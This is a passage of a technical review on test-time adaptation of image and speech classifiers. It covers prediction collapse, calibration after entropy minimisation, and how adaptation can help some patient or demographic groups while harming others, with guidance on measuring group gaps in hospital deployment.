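Nielen and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. A distribution shift moves the internal features of some classes across the model's decision boundary, which Tent leaves fixed, so the model over-predicts certain answers before it adapts at all. They call this prediction bias. Entropy minimisation then draws the mixed group of images more tightly together on the wrong side of the boundary. They measured how often the model gave the affected answer before and after adaptation:

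| Shift | Answer | True share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides, hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Tumour | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
| Slides, hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Tumour | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-C, heaviest fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Adaptation corrected a moderate bias at hospital 4 but worsened a severe one at hospital 5 until the model collapsed and caught no tumours. Before adapting, the model had flagged only 15% of the images there, so it could have caught at most 30% of the tumours.

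Their remedy, Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), divides each image's loss by the share of recent predictions that went to the same answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{H_i}{K\,\hat P(\hat y_i)}$$

Here B is the batch size, H is the entropy of a prediction, K is the number of classes and P̂ is a running estimate of how often the model predicts class ŷ. In the ten-X-ray example, each "no pneumonia" image gets a weight of 0.71 and each "pneumonia" image 1.67, so the first update does not change the offset.

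On the hospital slides, DSBR raised balanced accuracy from 87.4% to 96.5%, while Tent reached 87.9%, and accuracy did not collapse for any pair of hospitals. Across the four medical datasets, DSBR raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 points for the same network and 2.6 for the other. On brain scans, however, it lowered the second network's accuracy from 37.2% to 36.5%.

Much of DSBR's nine-point gain in balanced accuracy on the slides probably came from moving the threshold between "tumour" and "normal" rather than from recognising tumours better. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The source model already had an AUC of 97.0%, and DSBR raised it only to 98.8%. Tent lowered it to 93.9%. A hospital with a few labelled images could try moving the frozen model's threshold before it considers adaptation.

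Researchers disagree about the cause of collapse. Niu and colleagues, who developed SAR, blamed a small set of images that produce very large gradients. Nielen and colleagues tested this by ranking images by their initial gradient and adapting the model to each part of the ranking separately. Every part gave nearly the same results, whether or not the run collapsed. They conclude that large gradients are a symptom of collapse. They still expect filtering out high-entropy images to help, because images that have drifted across the decision boundary tend to lie close to it, where entropy is high.

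### Streams that lack some classes

DSBR is designed to give every predicted class equal influence, but a real stream may contain some classes rarely or not at all. *Logit-Adjusted Test-Time Adaptation under Partial Class Imbalance* (Weerasinghe, Tennakoon and colleagues) gives the example of a wildlife camera that sees only a few species for weeks. The paper shows mathematically that entropy minimisation on such a stream moves batch normalisation's shift parameter β towards the classes present. This raises the logits of those classes for every image, including images of the absent classes.

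Their main experiment used a stream of 150,000 images, including repeats, from only 100 of ImageNet-C's 1,000 classes. Throughout the run, they measured accuracy on separate images from all 1,000 classes. At the heaviest level of corruption, a ResNet-50 without adaptation scored 18.0%. Tent averaged 23.7%, but its peak accuracy was 64% higher than its average, so it improved and then lost much of that gain. On five of the 15 corruptions, its average was below that of the unadapted model. SAR averaged 32.6%, with a peak only 9% above its average.

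Logit adjustment remedies this by adding the logarithm of each class's estimated frequency to that class's logit before computing the entropy. A class that has not appeared then has almost no probability in the loss, so suppressing it in the model itself barely lowers the loss. Adjustment raised Tent's average to 34.4% and cut the gap between its peak and average to 4.7%. SAR's average rose to 34.5%.

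These gains come from datasets with at least 100 classes and may not extend to a two-class model. In the ten-X-ray example, logit adjustment would increase the first push towards "no pneumonia" by almost half, because it raises the confidence of the seven majority predictions to near the level where entropy minimisation pushes hardest.

When images arrived one class at a time, DSBR's accuracy with a vision transformer depended on how quickly it forgot earlier predictions. It was 56.2% with slower forgetting and 42.2% with faster forgetting, compared with 53.0% for Tent and 39.8% without adaptation. A hospital would have to choose the setting without labels.

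### Long streams and resets

Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran a stream of 256 batches through six heavy corruptions without resetting the model. None of the methods collapsed. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent's accuracy had risen from 74.4% to 76.4%. However, the classes in the dataset were equally common, and 256 batches of 64 X-rays would be only about 16,000 images.

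Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, built a stream of millions of images in which one corruption gradually gives way to another. All but one of the leading methods they tested, including some designed to prevent collapse, eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Their own method, which restores the source parameters every 1,000 updates, matched or beat the others.

Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, took the model through the same series of conditions 20 times. Existing methods accumulated errors and became less accurate, although a model that retains what it learns should do at least as well each time the conditions recur. The paper's method, PeTTA, estimates how far the model has drifted towards collapse and pulls it more strongly towards the source model as the drift grows.

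A scheduled reset needs no such estimate and limits how long any error can last, but a model can collapse before the next reset. On ImageNet-C fog, Nielen and colleagues saw Tent's predictions concentrate on a single class within a few hundred batches. An operator therefore has to test the reset interval on the kind of data stream the model will receive.

### Accuracy and reliability in vision-language models

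Checking a model's answers reveals collapse, but adaptation can also make its confidence less reliable while accuracy rises. The broadest evidence comes from TTA-VLM, a benchmark that Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Illusion of Progress*. It covers vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a cat". The benchmark includes 15 datasets and 15 adaptation methods, eight episodic and seven online. Most tests use CLIP, a popular model of this kind.

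The episodic methods here reset after every image. They make 63 altered copies of each image and use the model's predictions on these copies to adjust the text prompt, the image features or the final vote. The online methods carry information forward, often in a memory of earlier images rather than in changed weights.

Sheng and colleagues measured three things besides accuracy. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. To test detection of unfamiliar inputs, they removed half the classes from the list of possible answers and calculated how well confidence separated images of the remaining classes from the rest, where 50% is chance. For adversarial robustness, they made tiny changes to images that were designed to fool CLIP, and measured accuracy on the results. The episodic methods scored as follows, averaged over ten specialised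 datasets such as flowers, cars and satellite images:

| Episodic method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen CLIP) | 55.8% | 5.7% | 66.2% | 1.8% |
| TPT | 57.8% | 11.3% | 64.6% | 1.9% |
| C-TPT | 57.4% | 6.6% | 65.6% | 1.8% |
| RLCF | 57.1% | 20.3% | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| MTA | 56.8% | 12.2% | 63.5% | 26.1% |
| ZERO | 55.8% | not measured | 63.6% | 37.7% |
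| TPS | 56.9% | 21.2% | 65.1% | 2.0% |
| R-TPT | 56.4% | 11.3% | 63.6% | 37.6% |

The last column comes from a larger version of CLIP. An eighth method, TTL, scored 9.8% there.

TPT, the oldest of these methods, was the most accurate. Gains were larger on five ImageNet datasets, where the frozen model scored 44.2% and the episodic methods scored between 46.2% and 47.5%. The gains were less dependable on other models. On SigLIP, which resembles CLIP but was trained with a different objective, only TPT beat the frozen model on the specialised datasets. On a version of CLIP trained to resist attacks, C-TPT gained 0.3 points and the other episodic methods tested lost accuracy.

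On average, every episodic method worsened calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. C-TPT lost the least, 0.9 points in calibration and 0.6 in detection, because it includes a term that spreads the text features of different classes further apart. Its designers had linked this spread to better calibration.

Robustness to attack did not follow the same pattern, although Sheng and colleagues list it among the qualities that adaptation sacrifices. The frozen model had almost no robustness to begin with, scoring only 1.8%. That figure comes almost entirely from the aircraft dataset, where the reported scores may be a copying error because they nearly match another CLIP model's scores on unattacked images. MTA, ZERO and R-TPT, which combine predictions from several altered copies of each image, improved robustness greatly. However, the attacks targeted the frozen model, and an attacker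 who knew which method was in use might do better.

For the online methods, the benchmark measured how much accuracy on ordinary images changed when unfamiliar or adversarial images entered the same stream:

| Online method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Change with unfamiliar images (points) | Change with adversarial images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDA | 58.1% | 9.2% | −0.35 | −1.60 |
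| DMN | 58.1% | 12.9% | +0.10 | −0.18 |
| OnZeta | 57.6% | not reported | −1.20 | −1.81 |
| BoostAdapter | 58.6% | 17.3% | −0.13 | −1.37 |
| DPE | 57.6% | not reported | −2.07 | −0.21 |
| ECALP | 59.4% | 32.2% | −0.31 | −1.44 |
| DynaPrompt | 56.7% | 7.4% | −0.22 | +0.10 |

Storing information from earlier images improved accuracy on these datasets, but every online method with a reported calibration error was worse calibrated than frozen CLIP. ECALP was the most accurate and by far the worst calibrated. Contaminated streams had almost no effect on DMN and DynaPrompt.

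### Why confidence outruns accuracy

Minimizing entropy makes a model overconfident. Suppose a model gives each of 100 X-rays a 60% probability of pneumonia and 60 of the patients have it, so the model is perfectly calibrated on them. Ten entropy updates with a learning rate of 1, applied to each logit separately, raise each probability to 90%. The model still predicts pneumonia for all 100 and is still right for 60, so its calibration error has risen from zero to 30 percentage points. Every update raises confidence, but accuracy changes only when an update moves an image across the decision boundary.

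*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that calibration error rose steadily as Tent adapted to CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise, roughly tripling by the end of the stream.

Even so, an adapted model can be better calibrated than the frozen one. In *MIRA* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a frozen network tested on CIFAR-100-C had an average confidence of 75% but an accuracy of only 54%, a calibration error of 21.1%. Tent raised accuracy to 68% while average confidence stayed at 75%, and the error fell to 6.9%. In the TTA-VLM tests, CLIP started with a calibration error of only 5.7% and gained little accuracy, so extra confidence did more harm. Whether adaptation improves calibration thus depends on how overconfident the frozen model is and how much accuracy the updates recover.

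MIRA, a recent method, reduces calibration error by changing how much each image influences the updates. It makes small random changes to the model's final layer and gives less weight to images whose predictions vary as a result. Added to Tent, it cut calibration error from 6.9% to 4.5% on CIFAR-100-C and from 4.8% to 3.6% on ImageNet-C, and raised accuracy by 0.9 and 2.8 points respectively. It also reduced the error of three other methods, EATA, SAR and ROID, on both datasets. With CLIP on CIFAR-10-C, the reduction was proportionally much smaller, from 36.3% to 33.6%.

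Nam and colleagues' method, SICL, replaces the model's stated confidence without changing how the model updates. It makes 20 variants of an image's internal features that differ in style, such as contrast or colour, and bases the confidence on how many receive the original answer. It lowers that confidence if the model gives the same answer when the content is scrambled, which is a sign of collapse. For Tent on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-50, SICL had a calibration error of 6.4%, compared with 9.4% to 56.7% for four other correction methods. Its average advantage of 13 points is over those methods, not over uncorrected adaptation. SICL can help a hospital decide which diagnoses a radiologist should check, although it does not correct wrong ones.

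### What to compare before deployment

A hospital should compare three versions of its model on the same images: the frozen source model, an episodic version that resets after every batch, and a continual version that never resets. Comparing the frozen and episodic versions shows whether adaptation helps at all, and comparing the episodic and continual versions shows whether carrying updates forward helps or harms accuracy. The CIFAR-10-C results suggest that adaptation will help little if the frozen model has lost little accuracy on the new scanner.

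The test stream should keep the X-rays in the order they arrived, with pneumonia as common as it is among the hospital's patients. Shuffling the images or balancing the classes would remove the conditions that lead to collapse. The stream should also contain as many images as the model will process between resets. If the hospital has too few, it can replay them several times, as Hoang and colleagues did, though this cannot reproduce conditions that have not yet occurred.

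Accuracy averaged over the stream can hide a late collapse. A model that is right 90% of the time on the first 9,000 images and 50% on the last 1,000 averages 86%. Nielen and colleagues therefore set aside a fifth of the medical images and tested the final adapted model on them. A hospital can repeat this test at regular intervals, recording balanced accuracy, calibration error and the share of patients who receive each answer. Measuring that share requires no labels, so staff can keep tracking it after deployment, alongside statistical alarms. With 1,000 labelled X-rays and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about one percentage point, which is small enough to detect a collapse but too large to detect the small losses that Guha Majumdar and Saha found under mild shifts. Comparing patient groups requires even more labels.

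## Whether updates help some groups and harm others

An update can raise a model's overall accuracy while making it wrong about everyone in a small group. Suppose the two-class X-ray model receives a batch of 100 patients. Ninety are in group A and all have pneumonia, while ten are in group B and are all healthy. The model gives 60 of the group A patients a logit of +1, the other 30 a logit of −0.1, and everyone in group B a logit of −0.2. A positive logit means "pneumonia", so the model is right for 60 of the 90 patients in group A and all ten in group B.

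The only adaptable parameter is an offset b, which the model adds to every logit. With a learning rate of 1, entropy minimisation changes b by the average push over the batch:

$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} z_i\,p_i(1-p_i)$$

The push is 0.1966 for a logit of +1, −0.0249 for −0.1 and −0.0495 for −0.2. The first update is therefore

$$\frac{60(0.1966) - 30(0.0249) - 10(0.0495)}{100} \approx 0.106$$

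A second update on the same batch, or on a new batch just like it, adds another 0.122.

| | Offset | Group A logits (60 / 30 patients) | Group B logit | Group A right | Group B right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adapting | 0 | +1.000 / −0.100 | −0.200 | 67% | 100% | 70% |
| After one update | +0.106 | +1.106 / +0.006 | −0.094 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After two updates | +0.228 | +1.228 / +0.128 | +0.028 | 100% | 0% | 90% |

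Overall accuracy has risen from 70% to 90%, while the predictions for group B have gone from all correct to all wrong. Stopping after one update would have been best, but an operator without diagnoses cannot know that. After the second update every logit is positive, so the model has collapsed, and later updates push it further in the same direction.

Group B is harmed in this example because it is small and the model's correct answers for it started close to the decision boundary. If group B's logits had started at −1, they would be about −0.81 after two updates, and the model would classify every member of both groups correctly. The example shows that such harm is possible, but it doesn't measure how often it happens.

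The example also shows why it is dangerous to judge fairness without diagnoses. The model flagged 67% of group A and nobody in group B before adapting, and everyone in both groups afterwards. The demographic parity gap fell from 67 percentage points to zero, even though every prediction that had been correct for group B became wrong.

### The nearest theory

The closest theoretical work is on semi-supervised learning, in which developers train a model on a small labelled dataset and then use its predictions as pseudo-labels for further training on a much larger unlabelled one. In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) argue that the groups for which the first model is most accurate gain most from the unlabelled data, because most of their pseudo-labels are correct. The model can become less accurate for a group with many wrong pseudo-labels. The paper's framework includes entropy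 minimisation as a special case, so it is relevant to test-time adaptation (TTA).

They measure each group's gain with a benefit ratio:

$$\text{BR} = \frac{a_{\text{semi}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}{a_{\text{ideal}} - a_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here the baseline is the group's accuracy when the model learns only from the labelled examples, "semi" is its accuracy after semi-supervised learning, and "ideal" is the accuracy it would reach if every example had a correct label. A ratio of 1 means the unlabelled data helped as much as labelled data would have, and a negative ratio means the unlabelled data lowered the group's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues call an algorithm fair when all groups have the same ratio, although groups with equal ratios can still have unequal accuracy.

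A hospital could compute the same ratio for an adapting model, using the source model as the baseline and a model fine-tuned on labelled local X-rays as the ideal. In the earlier case, adaptation raised the majority's accuracy from 80% to 88% and lowered the minority's from 75% to 65%. If both groups could reach 90% with labels, the ratio would be 0.80 for the majority and −0.67 for the minority. The ratio becomes unstable when the baseline is close to the ideal, because the denominator is then near zero.

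The main theorem puts an upper limit on the error after semi-supervised learning. The limit has three parts: the share of wrong pseudo-labels, the uncertainty left in those labels, and a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Comparing this limit with the corresponding one for the baseline gives an estimate of a group's benefit ratio:

$$\widehat{\text{BR}} = 1 - \frac{\bar\eta}{\Delta}, \qquad \Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N_L}} - \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{N}}$$

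In this formula, η̄ is the average share of wrong labels in the group's combined data, N<sub>L</sub> is its number of labelled examples, N is its total number of examples, and δ is the allowed probability that a limit fails. With 100 labelled examples out of 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Δ is 0.27. A group with 10% wrong labels then has an estimated ratio of 0.62, and one with 30% wrong labels has an estimated ratio of −0.13. The estimate compares upper limits on the errors, not the errors themselves, so it suggests but does not prove that the second group will lose.

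The experimental results mostly fit that tendency. On CIFAR-10 and a collection of questions from Yahoo! Answers, classes with higher starting accuracy tended to have higher benefit ratios, even though every class had the same number of examples. On CIFAR-100, some ratios were negative.

One dataset, Jigsaw, comes closer to demographic fairness. It consists of online comments that people have marked as toxic or not, along with the identities each comment mentions. The groups are therefore comments about Asian, Black, Latino or white people, and not people who use the model. Zhu and colleagues compared four ways of preparing the data:

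| Training data | Groups with a negative benefit ratio | Standard deviation across groups |
|---|---|---|
| 400 labelled comments, unbalanced | Toxic, white (−9.6%); non-toxic, Black (−8.3%); non-toxic, Latino (−13.8%) | 19.3% |
| 400, labelled comments balanced by group | Non-toxic, Black (−11.3%); non-toxic, Latino (−10.4%) | 17.3% |
| 400, labelled and unlabelled comments balanced | Non-toxic, white (−7.4%) | 15.3% |
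| 800, labelled and unlabelled comments balanced | None | 7.6% |

Balancing the groups and adding labels each spread the benefits more evenly. The groups that lost out varied by setting, so the results do not show that any one identity usually loses.

Several of the theory's assumptions fail when a deployed model updates itself:

- Semi-supervised learning keeps the labelled examples in the loss, where they restrain the model. Tent has no such examples.
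- The theory draws labelled and unlabelled data from the same distribution. Operators use TTA because the new data differ.
- The theory lets a finished model label everything once and then trains on the result. An adapting model makes new predictions after each small update, so its errors can build on one another.
- The theory treats the examples as independent. Patients in a hospital arrive in clusters, for instance during an outbreak.

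The theory gives a reason to expect unequal benefits, but a hospital cannot use it to predict which groups will be harmed. In the worked example, updating harmed group B, even though the source model had been perfectly accurate for that group. Starting accuracy is a poor guide to who will be harmed when the model's correct answers are barely on the right side of the decision boundary.

### Worst-group accuracy on birds and digits

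Experiments that report worst-group accuracy for adapting models mostly use groups of images rather than groups of people. Besides Waterbirds, with its combinations of bird and background, researchers use ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicted the label in training but misleads the model afterwards. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, compared five methods on both datasets, including their own, DualTTA:

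| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 81.8% | 62.9% | 63.5% | 20.1% |
| Tent | 83.6% | 55.0% | 56.5% | 9.0% |
| SAR | 82.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 11.8% |
| EATA | 80.7% | 52.2% | 60.7% | 17.6% |
| DeYO | 87.2% | 72.0% | 78.0% | 65.6% |
| DualTTA | 88.4% | 72.5% | 82.1% | 68.8% |

On Waterbirds, Tent and SAR followed the pattern in the worked example. Tent raised average accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 7.9 points. Someone who checked only the average would have approved the update. On ColoredMNIST, average and worst-group accuracy both fell, so someone checking only the average would have noticed a problem.

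DeYO and DualTTA raised both figures on both datasets without knowing which group an image belonged to. Both methods test what a prediction depends on. DeYO shuffles patches of an image to scramble its shapes, and skips the image if the prediction stays the same.

DualTTA adds the opposite test, which alters the image's style but not its content by slightly changing the mean and spread of its internal features. If a prediction holds when the style changes but not when the patches are shuffled, DualTTA treats it as likely correct and lowers its entropy. If the pattern is reversed, DualTTA treats the prediction as likely wrong and raises its entropy, so the model becomes less sure of it. On 50,000 ImageNet-C images with impulse noise, 71% of the predictions classed as likely correct were correct, and 82% of those classed as likely wrong were wrong.

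This selection helps a group whose disadvantage comes from a misleading cue, such as a background or a colour. It helps less when the model performs badly on a group for another reason, such as too few training images of older patients' lungs. Results on Waterbirds therefore transfer best to cases such as a classifier that recognises the portable scanner instead of the disease.

Small differences in such tables also need caution, because repeated runs of the same method can give different results. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran DeYO five times on ImageNet-C images with heavy zoom blur, processing one image at a time and changing only the random seed. The final entropy stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Many different models can reach about the same entropy loss, so minimising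 it does not determine whose images the model classifies correctly. To address this, Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of the normalisation parameters along different paths and combine the resulting predictions.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which studies speech-recognition models, cites earlier research that found group fairness measures vary sharply between training runs, mainly because of the order of the data. Those results concern ordinary training, but there is good reason to suspect the same sensitivity in a deployed model that keeps updating, since it learns from inputs in whatever order people submit them.

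### Studies of people

Direct evidence on demographic groups is limited. Besides the older Korean faces and the diabetes survey described earlier, it consists of a few small studies of faces and speech, and most of their results are favourable.

The clearest claim about fairness comes from *Temporal Consistency based Test Time Adaptation*, a 2023 workshop paper by Honarmand, Mutlu and colleagues. The team adapted models that predict gender from videos of faces. Consecutive frames show the same person, so the method updates some of the model's parameters to make its predictions agree across frames. The team tested it on Casual Conversations, a video dataset designed for measuring fairness. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), which introduced the dataset, had found that gender classifiers were on average more than 20% less precise on the two darkest skin types. Honarmand and colleagues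 report that adaptation significantly reduced disparities across skin tones, ages and lighting conditions.

The abstract gives no figures, so it does not show how large the improvement was or whether any group lost accuracy. The method also rewards consistent answers, whether or not they are correct. If the model makes the same mistake about a person in every frame, its answers already agree and the update has nothing to correct. The method should help most where the answer changes from frame to frame, as it may in poor light.

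*SGEM* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested an entropy-based method for speech recognition on recordings of English by speakers of six other languages. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

| Speaker's first language | Word error rate before | Word error rate after SGEM | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
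| Arabic | 32.5% | 26.5% | 18% |
| Mandarin | 28.5% | 23.1% | 19% |
| Hindi | 15.7% | 12.3% | 22% |
| Korean | 23.3% | 19.5% | 16% |
| Spanish | 35.7% | 29.3% | 18% |
| Vietnamese | 18.5% | 15.4% | 17% |

All six speakers benefited. The Spanish speaker had the highest error rate and the Hindi speaker the lowest. The difference between their error rates fell from 20 points to 17, but the ratio rose from 2.3 to 2.4, so whether the gap shrank depends on the measure. An evaluator has to choose between differences and ratios before seeing the results.

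The experiment used one randomly chosen speaker for each of six languages, so the table cannot support conclusions about accents. The experiment also included no native speakers for comparison.

Children's speech is harder for most recognisers than adults' speech. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Test-Time Adaptation for Personalized Child Speech Recognition*, applied SGEM and an older method, SUTA, to children's recordings. They report significant improvements on average and across individual children, but warn that the methods may help less with non-linguistic sounds. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, describes the same study less favourably, saying that the average reductions in error were small, that the gains varied between children, and that some children's error rates rose. The two descriptions are compatible if error rates fell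 for most children and rose for a few. The study covers only children, so it does not show whether the gap between children and adults narrowed.

The survey also describes methods that estimate a few speaker-specific parameters from a short recording. These methods lowered word error rates for elderly speakers and people with dysarthria, a disorder that weakens control of the speech muscles.

In the speech studies, SGEM restores the source model after every utterance, and SUTA was likewise designed to adapt to a single utterance, so one speaker's recording cannot change the model that another speaker uses. This prevents the harm in the worked example, where a confident majority shifts the answers for a minority. Favourable results with such resets are therefore weak evidence about a hospital model that all patients share and that never resets. The studies described here barely test that case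 for sex, race, age, accent and skin tone.

### Evidence from adaptation before deployment

*FairDomain* (Tian, Wen and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study of patients, but it covers a different procedure, in which developers adapt a model to new data before releasing it and then leave it fixed. The researchers trained classifiers to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, from one type of retinal image and adapted them to another. Their methods used labelled images of the first type and unlabelled images of the second, and so used far more information than Tent does.

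Every patient had both types of image, so only the imaging changed in the shift, whereas in most medical comparisons the patients differ too. The classification dataset covers 10,000 patients, with 2,000 used for testing. The results below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance.

| Model and images | Non-Hispanic | Hispanic | Gap | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
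| Unadapted, original image type | 0.806 | 0.727 | 0.079 | 0.788 | 0.730 | 0.815 |
| Unadapted, new image type | 0.539 | 0.501 | 0.038 | 0.555 | 0.511 | 0.524 |
| CGDM, new image type | 0.620 | 0.554 | 0.066 | 0.662 | 0.604 | 0.671 |
| CDTrans, new image type | 0.635 | 0.579 | 0.056 | 0.658 | 0.614 | 0.628 |
| CDTrans with fairness module, new image type | 0.638 | 0.589 | 0.049 | 0.663 | 0.619 | 0.631 |

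Both standard adaptation methods, CGDM and CDTrans, raised the AUC of every group but widened the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients. The unadapted model was almost useless for everyone on the new images, with an AUC of 0.501 for Hispanic patients, barely above chance. Its gap was the smallest as a result, which made it the fairest model if judged by the gap alone. Most people would prefer CDTrans, which helped both groups, even though its gap was larger.

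Tian and colleagues write that disparities between groups generally grow when a model moves to a new type of image. In their glaucoma classification results, however, the gaps for race and ethnicity both shrank as accuracy fell sharply. An audit should report each group's performance alongside the gap, or it may favour a model that performs equally badly for every group.

The ethnic comparison is also imprecise. Hispanic patients made up 4% of the classification dataset. If the test set had the same mix, it contained about 80 of them. If half of them had glaucoma, the standard error of their AUC would be about 0.06, which is larger than the difference between any two adapted models in the table. The direction of the overall gain is believable, but the ranking of methods by ethnic gap could easily change with another set of patients.

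### Measuring a group gap on a live stream

A hospital usually has neither labels nor group membership at the moment of prediction, so it must reconstruct the group gap afterwards.

Labels arrive late, often after the model has changed. For example, a radiologist may confirm or reject a diagnosis of pneumonia days after the model classified the X-ray. The hospital should therefore store each prediction with its time and the version of the parameters that produced it, and use the radiologist's eventual finding to evaluate that version. Using it to evaluate the current model would mix up the effects of different updates.

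Labels also arrive selectively, because doctors are more likely to investigate patients the model flags than patients it clears. Missed cases are therefore less likely to come to light. If adaptation makes the model miss more pneumonia among older patients, routine records may show little sign of it. The hospital can avoid this bias by having radiologists read a random sample of images from each group without seeing the model's output. The sample can include extra patients from small groups, as long as the hospital corrects for this when it calculates overall accuracy.

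Records may not include group membership. Patients can report it themselves where the law allows the hospital to ask, or software can estimate it from names or images. Errors in these estimates can make the gap between groups look much smaller than it is. Suppose a group makes up 10% of patients and the software assigns 10% of each group to the wrong one, independently of the diagnostic model's errors. Half of the patients assigned to the small group would then belong to the large one, and a true gap of ten points would appear as about five. The shift that degrades the diagnoses may also degrade image-based estimates of group membership.

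Small groups leave a lot to chance. If the hospital has labels for 900 patients from one group and 100 from another, and the model is 90% accurate for both, the standard error of the measured gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{900} + \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} \approx 0.032$$

The 95% interval extends about six points either way, so a real gap of five points could easily go unnoticed. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, so labelling more patients from the larger one would barely reduce it. Comparing the adapted model with the frozen source model on the same patients gives a more sensitive test of the effect of adaptation, because only the patients for whom the two models disagree count towards the difference.

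*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces fixed limits on the gap with a statistical test that adapts to group size. The test checks demographic parity, so it needs predictions and group membership but not diagnoses. It counts the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a standard large-sample confidence interval. Otherwise, it starts from a neutral assumption about the four probabilities, updates it with the counts and simulates the range of plausible gaps.

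Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small for any result to be conclusive. Suppose a model flags 10% of all patients. Even if it flags no one in a group, the group needs at least 35 members before the test can show that the model flags it too rarely. If the model flagged the group at the same rate as everyone else, the chance that none of the 35 would be flagged is 0.9<sup>35</sup>, or about 2.5%. Narrower groups, such as women over 80 from one ethnic minority, may take months to reach 35 members, while the model continues to change.

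Waiting for more data creates another problem, because a score calculated over the whole stream can hide a recent change. Suppose a model flags 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones in the first half of the year, and the reverse in the second half. If the number of patients in each group is steady, the model has flagged 20% of each group over the year and the cumulative gap is zero, even though the daily gap was always 20 points. A long period without a gap can also dilute a recent gap, just as a long period of high accuracy can hide a late collapse.

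Lammers, Hinder and colleagues, in *Drift-Aware Evaluation of Fair Stream Learning*, demonstrated the problem in 2026 on public datasets about income (Adult) and school grades (Student), into which they had introduced artificial changes. They divided each stream wherever software detected a change, measured the gap in demographic parity within each part, and averaged the results:

| Stream | Cumulative gap | Average over detected parts | Average over true parts |
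|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender switch | 3.1 points | 28.4 points | 28.4 points |
| Adult, debiasing | 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Student, support for boys | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Student, adjusted grades | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

On the first stream, the usual cumulative score missed about nine tenths of the disparity. On the third, the change was too weak for the software to detect, and the new score was no better than the cumulative one.

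A simpler approach is to divide the stream into windows of equal length, but the measured gap then depends on that length. Short windows contain too few people, so chance differences look like unfairness. Long windows mix periods with different gaps. In a test on the Student data, the measured gap in true-positive rates varied between roughly 2 and 9 points as the length and overlap of the windows changed. An operator could choose a window that makes the model look fair, so the hospital should fix the length in advance.

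The detector that Lammers and colleagues used detects changes in the labels and the mix of groups. But an adapting model can start treating a group differently when neither has changed, as it did after two identical batches in the worked example. A hospital should therefore also divide its records into periods at every reset and, between resets, after a set number of updates. It can then report the latest period next to the long-run average.

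### Updates designed to be fair

Knowing who belongs to which group does not by itself make entropy minimisation fair. In the worked example, the software could give groups A and B equal total weight in the average instead of letting group A count for nine tenths. The predictions for group B would then become wrong at the fifth update instead of the second. Weighting the images by predicted answer, as DSBR does, would delay the change to the third update. Reweighting slows the drift, but the loss still contains no information about which answers are correct. Fairness-aware methods need another source of information, and they differ mainly in which source they use.

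*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) sorts fairness methods by whether labels and sensitive attributes are available in the new data. Most methods that adapt by adjusting the data don't need labels for the new data, but they do need group membership. Some methods correct a model's outputs using each group's true-positive and false-positive rates in the new setting, and measuring those rates first requires labelled cases.

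Research on fair learning from data streams usually makes even stronger assumptions. In *Online Fairness-Aware Learning with Imbalanced Data Streams* (2021), the model receives the true answer after each prediction and learns from it. This suits a website that finds out within seconds whether a user clicked. If a hospital received each diagnosis that quickly, it could train its model on the diagnoses directly and would have little need for TTA.

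Two methods from 2026 do update models during use without labels. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) addresses bias in how vision-language models handle queries about people. For example, a search for pictures of doctors might return mostly men. The method adapts the model towards a chosen distribution of gender, age or race, guided by a stronger model's scores of the results. The paper tests it on the image datasets FairFace, UTKFace and FACET, which all show people.

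Its ethics statement warns that the stronger model may pass on its own biases and that the target distribution, such as equal shares for every group, may be wrong for the task. Equal shares make sense for a picture search but not for a diagnosis such as pneumonia, which is more common in some groups than others. The statement advises against high-stakes use without further validation and oversight.

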